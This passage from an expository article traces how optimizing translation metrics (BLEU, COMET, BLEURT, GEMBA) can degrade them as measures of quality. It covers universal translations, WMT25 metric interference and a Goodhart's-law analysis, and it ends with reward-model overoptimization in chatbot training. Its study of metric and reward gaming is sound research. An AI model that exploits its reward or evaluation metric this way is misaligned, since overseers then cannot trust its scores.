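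Here θ is the network's parameters, eₛ,ₖ is the k-th candidate for source sentence fₛ, rₛ is the reference, and Δ is the error, such as 1 minus sentence-level BLEU+1. The network can produce too many translations to list, so the sum covers only a sample of them. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), which describes a system built for a shared task on Asian languages, used 20 samples per sentence and set α to 0.005.

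An α of 0.005 almost removes the differences in probability between the samples. If one candidate has a probability of e⁻¹⁰ and another e⁻²⁰, the first is about 22,000 times as probable, but raising both to the power 0.005 reduces that ratio to 1.05. Training then depends mainly on how each candidate's error compares with the average. If three samples have errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is about 0.5, and training makes the first more probable and the third less probable.

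Shen and colleagues also asked two people to compare Chinese–English translations produced before and after this training. The evaluators preferred the new translation in about 54% of cases and the old one in about 23%. The test was small and run by the method's designers, but it suggested that training a neural system to improve BLEU could produce translations that people preferred.

### Google's test of reinforcement learning

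A larger experiment the following year gave a different result. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu, Schuster and colleagues described Google's first large neural translation system, which they trained on likelihood and then refined with reinforcement learning, a method closely related to minimum risk training. The program samples translations, gives each a reward, and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. They also kept likelihood in the objective, with a small weight.

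Their reward was GLEU, a sentence-level metric similar to BLEU. GLEU is the number of matching sequences of one to four words, divided by the total number of such sequences in the output or the reference, whichever is larger. In the example about the Chinese delegation, the complete translation scores 20/34, or 0.59, and the fragment with no subject scores 18/30, or 0.60. The fragment still scores higher, but by less than it does on BLEU.

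Wu and colleagues then had people rate 500 English–French translations from each system on a scale from 0 to 6. The neural scores are for combinations of eight networks.

| System | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, likelihood training only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | | 4.82 |

Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.81 points but left the human rating essentially unchanged. Replacing a phrase-based system with a neural one had raised both scores. At the same rating gain per BLEU point, reinforcement learning would have raised the rating by about 0.14.

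Wu and colleagues suggested that a gain of 0.81 points may be too small for 500 ratings to detect, or that BLEU may not match the quality people perceive. The results are consistent with either explanation. For English–German, reinforcement learning lowered BLEU slightly, from 24.67 to 24.60 for single networks. On production data, Google's neural system made roughly 60% fewer translation errors than the phrase-based one on several language pairs, but those experiments left out reinforcement learning, so direct metric optimization did not contribute to the improvement.

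### A reward based on meaning

Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues took up the second explanation in *Beyond BLEU*. They kept minimum risk training but replaced BLEU with a measure of similarity in meaning. A small model, trained on paraphrases, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences of similar meaning. The reward is the similarity between the lists for the output and the reference, reduced if the two differ in length. An output with "will not attend" can then earn credit when the reference has "would boycott".

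Wieting and colleagues tested the new reward on translation into English from Czech, German, Russian and Turkish. Training with it gave better translations than training with BLEU, as measured by human evaluation, semantic similarity and BLEU itself. Their explanation for the higher BLEU scores was that BLEU gives many different candidates nearly the same low score, so the program has little basis for favoring one over another during training, while semantic similarity gives partial credit and a wider spread of scores.

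This is the result Och hoped for in 2003, although the researchers who designed the reward also ran the comparison. In phrase-based systems, by contrast, the best score on a metric usually came from tuning to that metric.

### Metrics that learn from human ratings

WMT had by then collected years of human ratings, and researchers began training neural networks to predict them. In 2020, Sellam, Das and Parikh introduced BLEURT, a general language model trained further on millions of artificially altered sentences and then on WMT's ratings. The same year, Rei, Stewart and colleagues introduced COMET, which takes the source sentence as input along with the output and the reference. Google's MetricX uses a larger language model in a similar way.

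Two later relatives of COMET are CometKiwi, which needs no reference translation, and xCOMET, which marks the errors it detects as well as scoring the translation. GEMBA instead prompts a large language model to rate the translation, without any training on ratings.

Learned metrics can recognize paraphrases and usually match human judgments better than BLEU does. But BLEU's weaknesses follow from a short formula, so researchers could explain why deleting words or balancing lengths across sentences raised the score. A learned metric has millions of parameters or more, and nobody can read its weaknesses from them. Researchers have often found these weaknesses by optimizing the metric and examining the resulting translations.

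### Choosing the candidate closest to the others

Decoding offers a way to optimize a metric without retraining the network. Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples a set of candidates C and outputs the one that has the highest average score when each of the others serves as its reference:

ê = the candidate e in C with the highest Σ u(e, e′), summed over the other candidates e′ in C

Here u is the metric. The reasoning is that candidates the network often produces are probably close to a good translation, so a candidate that resembles many of them is a safe choice.

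Suppose the network samples four translations of one sentence, and the metric counts shared words.

| Candidate | Words shared with each of the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: the firm cut 35 jobs | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 |
| B: the company cut 35 jobs | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| C: the company cut 53 jobs | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
| D: the company axed 35 jobs | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |

The program outputs B. The method scores each candidate against every other, so 100 candidates take 9,900 scores per sentence. An alternative that takes less computation is to score each candidate once with a metric that needs no reference, such as CometKiwi, and output the highest-scoring one. Researchers call both methods quality-aware decoding.

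In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022) tested minimum Bayes risk decoding with BLEURT, a learned metric. People rated the translations significantly higher than those from ordinary decoding, even though they had lower BLEU scores and much lower model probabilities. Choosing translations by a learned metric can therefore improve quality, at least when the network supplies reasonable candidates.

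### Wrong numbers and universal translations

The same method can reveal errors that a metric misses. If the metric in the example treated 35 and 53 as the same number, candidates B and C would both average 4.33, and the program might report the wrong number of lost jobs.

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) found this kind of weakness in COMET. They used it to choose among sampled translations between English and German, then checked which errors remained in the chosen translations. COMET was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names, and training it on additional artificial examples of such errors did not fully remove the problem. As with the versions of METEOR that favored recall, agreement with human judges on ordinary output had not revealed the weakness.

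Training allows a freer search than decoding, because the network can learn to produce sentences it would never have sampled before. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), Yan and colleagues used minimum risk training to optimize translation systems for a range of metrics, computing the error from the metric being optimized. For BLEURT and another neural metric, BARTScore, they found universal translations, which are fixed outputs that score highly regardless of the source sentence.

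BLEU does not have this weakness, since a fixed sentence shares few word sequences with most references. MERT could not have exploited it anyway, because a phrase-based system builds its output from phrases that match the source. Yan and colleagues attributed the learned metrics' weakness to bias in their training data and to the way some of them work. Adding a word-level constraint made the metrics more robust and improved the resulting translation systems.

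Universal translations are easy to notice, and a developer would not release a system that produced them. Training toward a learned metric can also work well. Direct Quality Optimization, published in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, uses a quality metric in place of human preferences and trains the network to favor translations that score higher on the metric. Human evaluation confirmed the improvement. The improvement extended to all the languages of a multilingual system, although the training covered only some of them, which makes it less likely that the system had just learned tricks that work in particular languages.

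### Interference between related metrics

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that testing a system with a different metric from the one it was tuned to is often an inadequate precaution if the two metrics are related. They call the problem metric interference and studied two common ways it arises. One is decoding with a quality metric. The other is filtering the training data with a metric, so that the system learns from sentence pairs the metric favors even though no one has optimized the metric directly.

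In both cases, the scores of individual translations predicted human judgment much less well, even when the evaluation metric was not the one that had influenced the system. Learned metrics often start from similar language models and train on the same WMT ratings, so they are likely to make similar errors. Pombal and colleagues proposed a correction, MINTADJUST, for evaluating systems that a metric has influenced.

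### WMT 2025

WMT's 2025 evaluation showed how far automatic and human rankings could diverge. Its organizers first published an automatic ranking of the entries. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that this ranking might favor systems that used metrics to choose among candidate translations.

The ranking, AutoRank, combined five scores for most languages. Two came from GEMBA, with GPT-4.1 and Command A as judges, and the others from MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi. Annotators then marked errors in the translations and, for 14 of 16 language pairs, scored each passage from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is the full report and gives the results.

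Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system from the Chinese company Tencent, came first on AutoRank in all 16 pairs except English–Bhojpuri. The annotators' scores left it statistically tied with the top entry in only two of those 15 pairs, English–Italian and English–Korean. The table shows seven of the 15. A range of ranks means that the differences were too small to separate the entries, and human translations count as an entry.

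| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Best system, human score | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English–Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| English–Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

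Kocmi and colleagues suggested that the system's training may explain the gap. Its developers had trained it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a translation for beating the average of a group sampled from the same source. The reward came from the largest version of xCOMET and from GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. AutoRank used a smaller xCOMET and GEMBA with other judges, so the training and test metrics were related but not identical, as in Pombal and colleagues' study.

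The organizers had included GEMBA partly to reduce AutoRank's bias toward systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations, but some teams had trained directly on GEMBA. The organizers had also published CometKiwi scores for most of the recommended training data, and teams that filtered their data with these scores may have caused a weaker form of the same problem.

The evidence is limited because no one submitted a version of Shy-hunyuan-MT without the metric-based reward. Interference also doesn't explain every mismatch between automatic and human rankings. For English–Maasai, the organizers used only chrF++, which compares characters and words with the reference. The system still ranked first on chrF++ and sixth with the annotators, though no system scored above 10 out of 100.

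The automatic ranking exaggerated the quality of Shy-hunyuan-MT, but the reward still produced a system that people rated among the best in most languages. For ten language pairs, it was the best system in the restricted track, where teams had to publish their models. For English–Russian, it beat every system except Gemini 2.5 Pro. A researcher who re-annotated 40 English–Serbian documents gave it 85.8, close to the 86.9 for human translations.

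Laniqo's entry is a closer comparison. In *Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task*, Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues (2025) started from EuroLLM-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter model. They trained it further to prefer better translations over worse ones, supplied it with similar human translations, and used quality-aware decoding. The organizers also ran EuroLLM-9B for English–Italian, but without the translation instructions its developers had tuned it for.

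| English–Italian system | AutoRank (1 is best) | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 8.4 | 72.1 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 15.2 | 56.6 |
| Laniqo | 7.6 | 53.4 |

The changes improved the model's AutoRank score from 15.2 to 7.6, ahead of Claude 4, but the annotators rated the result slightly below the original model. The comparison can't isolate the effect of decoding because several changes happened at once, and it covers only one language pair.

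The largest failure was in Egyptian Arabic, where annotators gave less than 4 out of 100 to each of the four judged systems with the best AutoRank scores. Annotators rated GPT-4.1 highest, but nine other judged systems had better AutoRank scores. Kocmi and colleagues noted that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. Metrics that aren't given the name of the target language would probably miss this error.

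The three Arabic annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.96, so noise in the human scores is an unlikely explanation. For English–Chinese, where the correlation was only 0.23, small differences between the human and automatic rankings mean much less. The Arabic failure may also have little to do with optimization, since a system could write the wrong variety of Arabic without having trained on a metric. But a developer who relied on such metrics would have seen no sign of the mistake.

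### Language models as judges in 2026

In 2025, the automatic ranking also helped decide which systems received human evaluation, so a system that scored well on the metrics could take the place of a better one. According to WMT26 (2026), the organizers would drop the preliminary automatic ranking for 2026 and have people judge all submitted systems except obviously broken ones.

In the 2026 results, large language models were the leading metrics both for ranking whole systems and for judging individual segments. A year earlier, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) had reported that they were strong at ranking systems, but that older metrics with access to a reference did better on segments. Tencent's report on its newest translation models, *Hy-MT3* (2026), reproduces the WMT results for eight language pairs and adds the company's own metric,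 TransRubric, with higher numbers meaning closer agreement with human judgments.

| Metric | Individual segments | Whole systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric, with Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.744 | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
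| xCOMET (largest version) | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi (2022 version) | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words, and chrF, which compares only character sequences, agreed with human judgments better than xCOMET did.

One possible reason is that developers had spent several years using xCOMET and related metrics to train systems and choose translations, so high scores no longer separated good systems from the rest. The metrics may also have worked poorly on the 2026 task, which added new languages and graded systems on how well they followed instructions about style and terminology. The table is not enough to tell these causes apart.

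Developers already use language models as judges to build translation systems as well as to test them. GEMBA supplied part of the reward for Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, and Tencent developed TransRubric to measure progress and guide model development. TransRubric compares a translation with a list of criteria, names each error and its severity, and gives a score from 0 to 100. The *Hy-MT3* team compared it with ten professional annotators on 651 translations. When TransRubric scored the same translation ten times, the scores had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, against 15.6 for the ten annotators. It picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, while the annotators averaged 54.7%. Experts had set the correct answers by revising the annotators' scores.

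A more consistent judge makes comparisons less noisy, but averaging more runs can't remove a preference that the judge shows every time, and an optimizer can exploit that preference. *Hy-MT3* may contain an example. Its general comparison of translation systems used two judges, one of them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That model also came first among the models that reason before answering, with 94.1 against 92.1 for the next best. On GEMBA, with an OpenAI model as the judge, it came fourth, with 82.7 against 83.3 for Claude Opus 5.5. The judge may favor translations like its own, or the two methods may reward different things. The comparison included no human ratings to settle which ranking was right.

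## How well the case fits Goodhart's law

Optimizing a translation metric can make it a worse guide to quality, whether the metric is a short formula or a large language model. The economist Charles Goodhart described the same problem in a 1975 article on British monetary policy, writing that an observed pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a central bank finds that inflation follows growth in a certain kind of bank deposit, and limits those deposits to hold inflation down. Banks and their customers can move money into other kinds of account, and growth in the limited deposits then stops tracking inflation.

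The better-known version, that turning a measure into a target spoils it as a measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audits of British universities. Her example was examinations, which become less useful for telling students apart as people come to expect good results.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

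- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a basketball team that drafts players by height alone.
- Extremal: the measure works in the usual range but not at extreme values. Some instruments read too low in winds above their design limit, so their highest readings understate the likely damage.
- Causal: acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who changes students' test scores makes the scores useless for measuring what they have learned.
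- Adversarial: people with other goals exploit the measure. In a story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

### Selection for noise

The regressional variant is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a system's score S is its true quality Q plus an independent error N. Both are normally distributed with an average of 0, and their variances are 1 and 0.25. The expected quality of a system with a given score is

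E[Q | S] = S × Cov(Q, S) / Var(S)

Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance of quality Q and score S equals the variance of Q, which is 1. The variance of S is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the expected quality of a system with score S is S/1.25, or 0.8 × S. A system chosen because it scored 2 points above average is expected to be only 1.6 points better than average.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton use the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and point out that true quality always rises with the score if noise is the only mechanism. Noise alone can therefore exaggerate an improvement, but it can't explain translations that get worse.

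The share of the gain that is real depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. Versions of one system that differ only in their weights probably vary less in quality than systems from different research groups. If the variance of quality is 0.05 and the error variance stays at 0.25, only 0.05/0.30, or 17%, of the apparent gain is real. Foster and Kuhn found something similar when they repeated tuning runs and the development scores predicted almost nothing about the scores on new text.

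Gao and colleagues treat such overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is the score on a limited sample. But *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition that includes it is very broad. Since every imperfect measure has some error, finding regressional effects in translation is weak support for calling tuning to BLEU a case of Goodhart's law.

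### Output outside the tested range

The extremal variant fits better. Early evidence for BLEU came from systems that had not been tuned to it and did not leave sentences blank to improve their scores. BLEU's tolerance of blank sentences mattered only when Chiang and colleagues gave MERT a rule that allowed them. Similarly, scores from the recall-heavy versions of METEOR agreed with human judgments on ordinary translations, but tuning to those versions produced padded translations.

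A calculation shows how this differs from noise. Suppose the score now equals quality, except that one candidate in 1,000 has a flaw that lowers its quality by 3 points and raises its score by 10. The table gives the average quality of the highest-scoring candidate, where 0 is the quality of an average candidate.

| Number of candidates | Ordinary noise | Rare flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
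| 100 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | −1.5 |

With 100 candidates or fewer, the search seldom finds the flaw and choosing by score works well, but with 1,000 it usually does, and the winner is worse than a candidate picked at random. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome depends on how often the measure is very wrong, that is, on the tail of its error distribution. They call the law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it does harm.

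The table also suggests why ordinary tuning did limited damage. The table's candidates are independent, while all the weight settings that MERT tries draw on translations that the same component models already score highly. Thousands of settings of ten to thirty weights can therefore produce little variety, which gives MERT few chances to find a rare flaw.

### Higher scores for the same translations

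The clearest examples of the causal variant come from changes to text processing, not from MERT. In *Metrics of MT Quality* (2020), notes for a course at Charles University in Prague, Ondřej Bojar lists what raised BLEU in his group's older Czech–English experiments. Splitting the text into words and punctuation marks the same way as the reference added 10.0 points, while adding parallel text from other subject areas and a bigger language model added only 5.0. Four replacement rules, such as changing "the U.S." to "the United States", added between 0.2 and 0.5 points on one test set. Bojar says such superficial changes gave large gains in BLEU with the same translation quality.

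These changes were harmless to readers, but they made scores from different research groups hard to compare. Bojar also describes an evaluation in which one of the references was the original English text that translators had put into Czech. The average score was 34.8, compared with 32.5 when all the references were translations back from Czech.

The adversarial variant requires someone whose goals differ from the evaluator's. MERT has no goals, but researchers had reasons to want high scores, since some funding programs required measured improvement. The nearest case is WMT's 2025 evaluation, in which automatic scores helped decide which systems people would judge, and some teams had trained on closely related metrics. That gave them an advantage in the automatic ranking, but it is not evidence that they meant to mislead anyone, since training on a metric was also a reasonable way to build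 a good system.

### A label applied afterwards

People described the problem long before they called it Goodhart's law. Och warned in 2003 that tuning might exploit a metric's weaknesses, and NIST complained in 2008 about systems that optimize their metric scores, both without mentioning the law.

The clearest link between minimum error rate training and Goodhart's law is recent. In 2025, 22 years after Och's paper, Pombal and colleagues listed the method among the uses of metrics that can distort evaluation, and cited Goodhart's law as the broader context. Researchers were by then already worried about learned metrics, so the label seems to have been applied in retrospect.

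Pombal and colleagues also cite the 2006 paper by Callison-Burch and colleagues as showing that optimizing a system for BLEU need not improve its translations. The paper's two counterexamples are weaker evidence for this than Pombal and colleagues suggest, because they compare different kinds of system, not one system before and after tuning.

### Whether BLEU became less informative

Calling BLEU tuning a case of Goodhart's law can mean that BLEU became a less informative measure of translation quality, that quality stopped improving, or that quality fell. These claims need different evidence. Strathern's wording covers only the first, since a score can become less informative while quality keeps improving.

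BLEU was a poor guide in some comparisons. Bojar reports that in translations where people had marked the errors, about 34% of the words had no match in the reference but contained no error, while 6% matched the reference and were wrong. Two systems can therefore differ a great deal in ways that BLEU doesn't measure. Bojar adds that BLEU often correlates poorly with human judgment when a comparison includes only the best systems.

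Not all of BLEU's weaknesses came from tuning. Good systems are hard to tell apart with any metric, and BLEU failed to credit acceptable synonyms before anyone tuned to it. Tuning also did not always make BLEU a poor measure. Across the six automatic systems in NIST's 2005 Arabic–English evaluation, most of them tuned to BLEU, it still explained most of the variation in human scores.

A direct test would compare how well a metric agrees with people on translations it has influenced and on those it hasn't. Pombal and colleagues did this for the learned metric COMET and found that its influence distorted the scores. In WMT's 2024 evaluation, a system that used COMET to choose its translations came first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but not with human judges. The evidence for BLEU is less direct and comes mainly from cases in which tuning raised or kept the score while the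 output visibly got worse, such as the deleted sentences and the grammar corrector that made almost no corrections.

### Whether quality stalled or fell

The best evidence on long-term quality comes from Graham and colleagues, who compared the best systems from WMT's 2007 and 2012 evaluations. WMT's judges ranked each year's systems against each other, which can't show whether the field has improved. Graham and colleagues instead had Mechanical Turk workers rate one translation at a time on a 100-point scale, for fluency and for how well it conveyed the meaning of a reference translation.

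One year's test text might have been harder than the other's, so the researchers also had the same current system translate both. Suppose the best system scored 50 in 2007 and 57 in 2012, while the current system scored 62 on the 2007 text and 59 on the 2012 text. The 2012 text is then 3 points harder, so the real improvement is 7 + 3 = 10 points.

They also mixed in translations that they had deliberately damaged, and discarded the ratings of workers who didn't reliably score these lower. This left about 140,000 of more than 220,000 ratings. Across seven European language pairs, quality rose by an average of 10 points in five years, with the largest gains in Czech–English.

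MERT was the dominant optimizer throughout this period, so the best systems kept improving while the field was tuning mostly to BLEU. The study doesn't show that the tuning caused the improvement, since systems also had more training text and better component models.

The tuning comparisons give little reason to think that quality would have risen faster with a target other than BLEU. People seldom preferred systems tuned to other metrics, and the clearest exceptions, TESLA and MEANT, came from studies that the metrics' designers ran.

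Quality fell in particular cases, when a system had an unusual way to raise its score or when the search could edit sentences directly. These cases fit the strong form of the law. They are evidence that optimization can make translations worse, but they don't establish that it usually did.

### BLEU's effect on which systems people built

A research field can optimize a metric without tuning any one system to it, by publishing and funding the approaches that score well. This selection could do damage that no comparison of tuning metrics would detect, because every system in those comparisons already belongs to a type the field favors.

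Bojar's notes say that BLEU led to a focus on phrase-based translation. BLEU rewards exact word sequences, and phrase-based systems assemble their output from sequences that human translators wrote. Bojar uses results from the 2008 WMT evaluation to show how this could make BLEU misleading. The scores below are for translation into Czech on text unlike the training data. Human scores closer to zero are better.

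| System | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Moses with added linguistic information | 11.93 | −2.89 |
| Standard Moses | 9.64 | −3.26 |
| PC Translator, a commercial system | 8.41 | −2.60 |
| TectoMT, which analyzes grammar in depth | 6.94 | −3.26 |

PC Translator came first with the judges but third on BLEU. On text similar to the training data, it came second with the judges but last on BLEU. A researcher who looked only at BLEU would have dropped the approach that the judges liked most.

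Callison-Burch and colleagues thought this had already happened, writing in 2006 that researchers had judged some lines of work unpromising because they had failed to raise BLEU. Researchers kept relying on BLEU after the bias was known. By 2015, *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation*, a set of lecture notes, taught students that BLEU underestimates systems that aren't phrase-based. According to Slator, a news site about the translation industry, a later review of 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 still criticized the field for relying on BLEU over all other automatic metrics.

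There are other explanations for the success of phrase-based systems. They were cheap to build for any language pair with enough translated text, and the Moses toolkit was free. Using BLEU also didn't stop the field from abandoning them, since neural systems scored higher both on BLEU and with human judges. If the metric did harm, it was probably by slowing work on approaches that readers liked but that scored poorly on BLEU. We can't tell how much, because we can't observe how the field would have developed with another metric.

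### Comparison with learned reward models

Researchers have measured the effect of over-optimization much more precisely in chatbot training. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimize the chatbot for the reward model's score. Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized for the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold model's score.

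One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, much like choosing among sampled translations with a metric that needs no reference. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which shows how far the outputs have moved from those of the original system. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score was close to

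R(d) = d × (α − βd)

α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute part of the shortfall in α to noise, and most of the eventual decline, which β describes, to the extremal variant. Larger reward models and more training data improved gold scores.

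Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons to train the reward model and a permitted KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings no benefit and may do harm.

In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). Under the simplest form of the law, this 500-fold increase raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The peak gold scores fitted the predicted curve closely. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well as one based on the square root of log M, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

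Both studies used a model in place of people, so neither captures the gap between what annotators choose and what they want. The comparison with translation is also imperfect because BLEU is a fixed formula. More data can make a reward model harder to exploit, but BLEU improves only if someone changes the formula, as Chiang and colleagues did with the strict brevity penalty.

Nobody has traced the same curve for BLEU with human judges, but two experiments described earlier suggest a similar shape. Shen and colleagues trained a neural system to improve its sentence-level BLEU, and evaluators preferred the new translations to the old ones more often than not. When Smith and colleagues edited translations directly to push BLEU much higher, evaluators more often preferred the originals. The experiments used different systems, languages and methods, so they don't show how far BLEU can rise before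 quality begins to fall.
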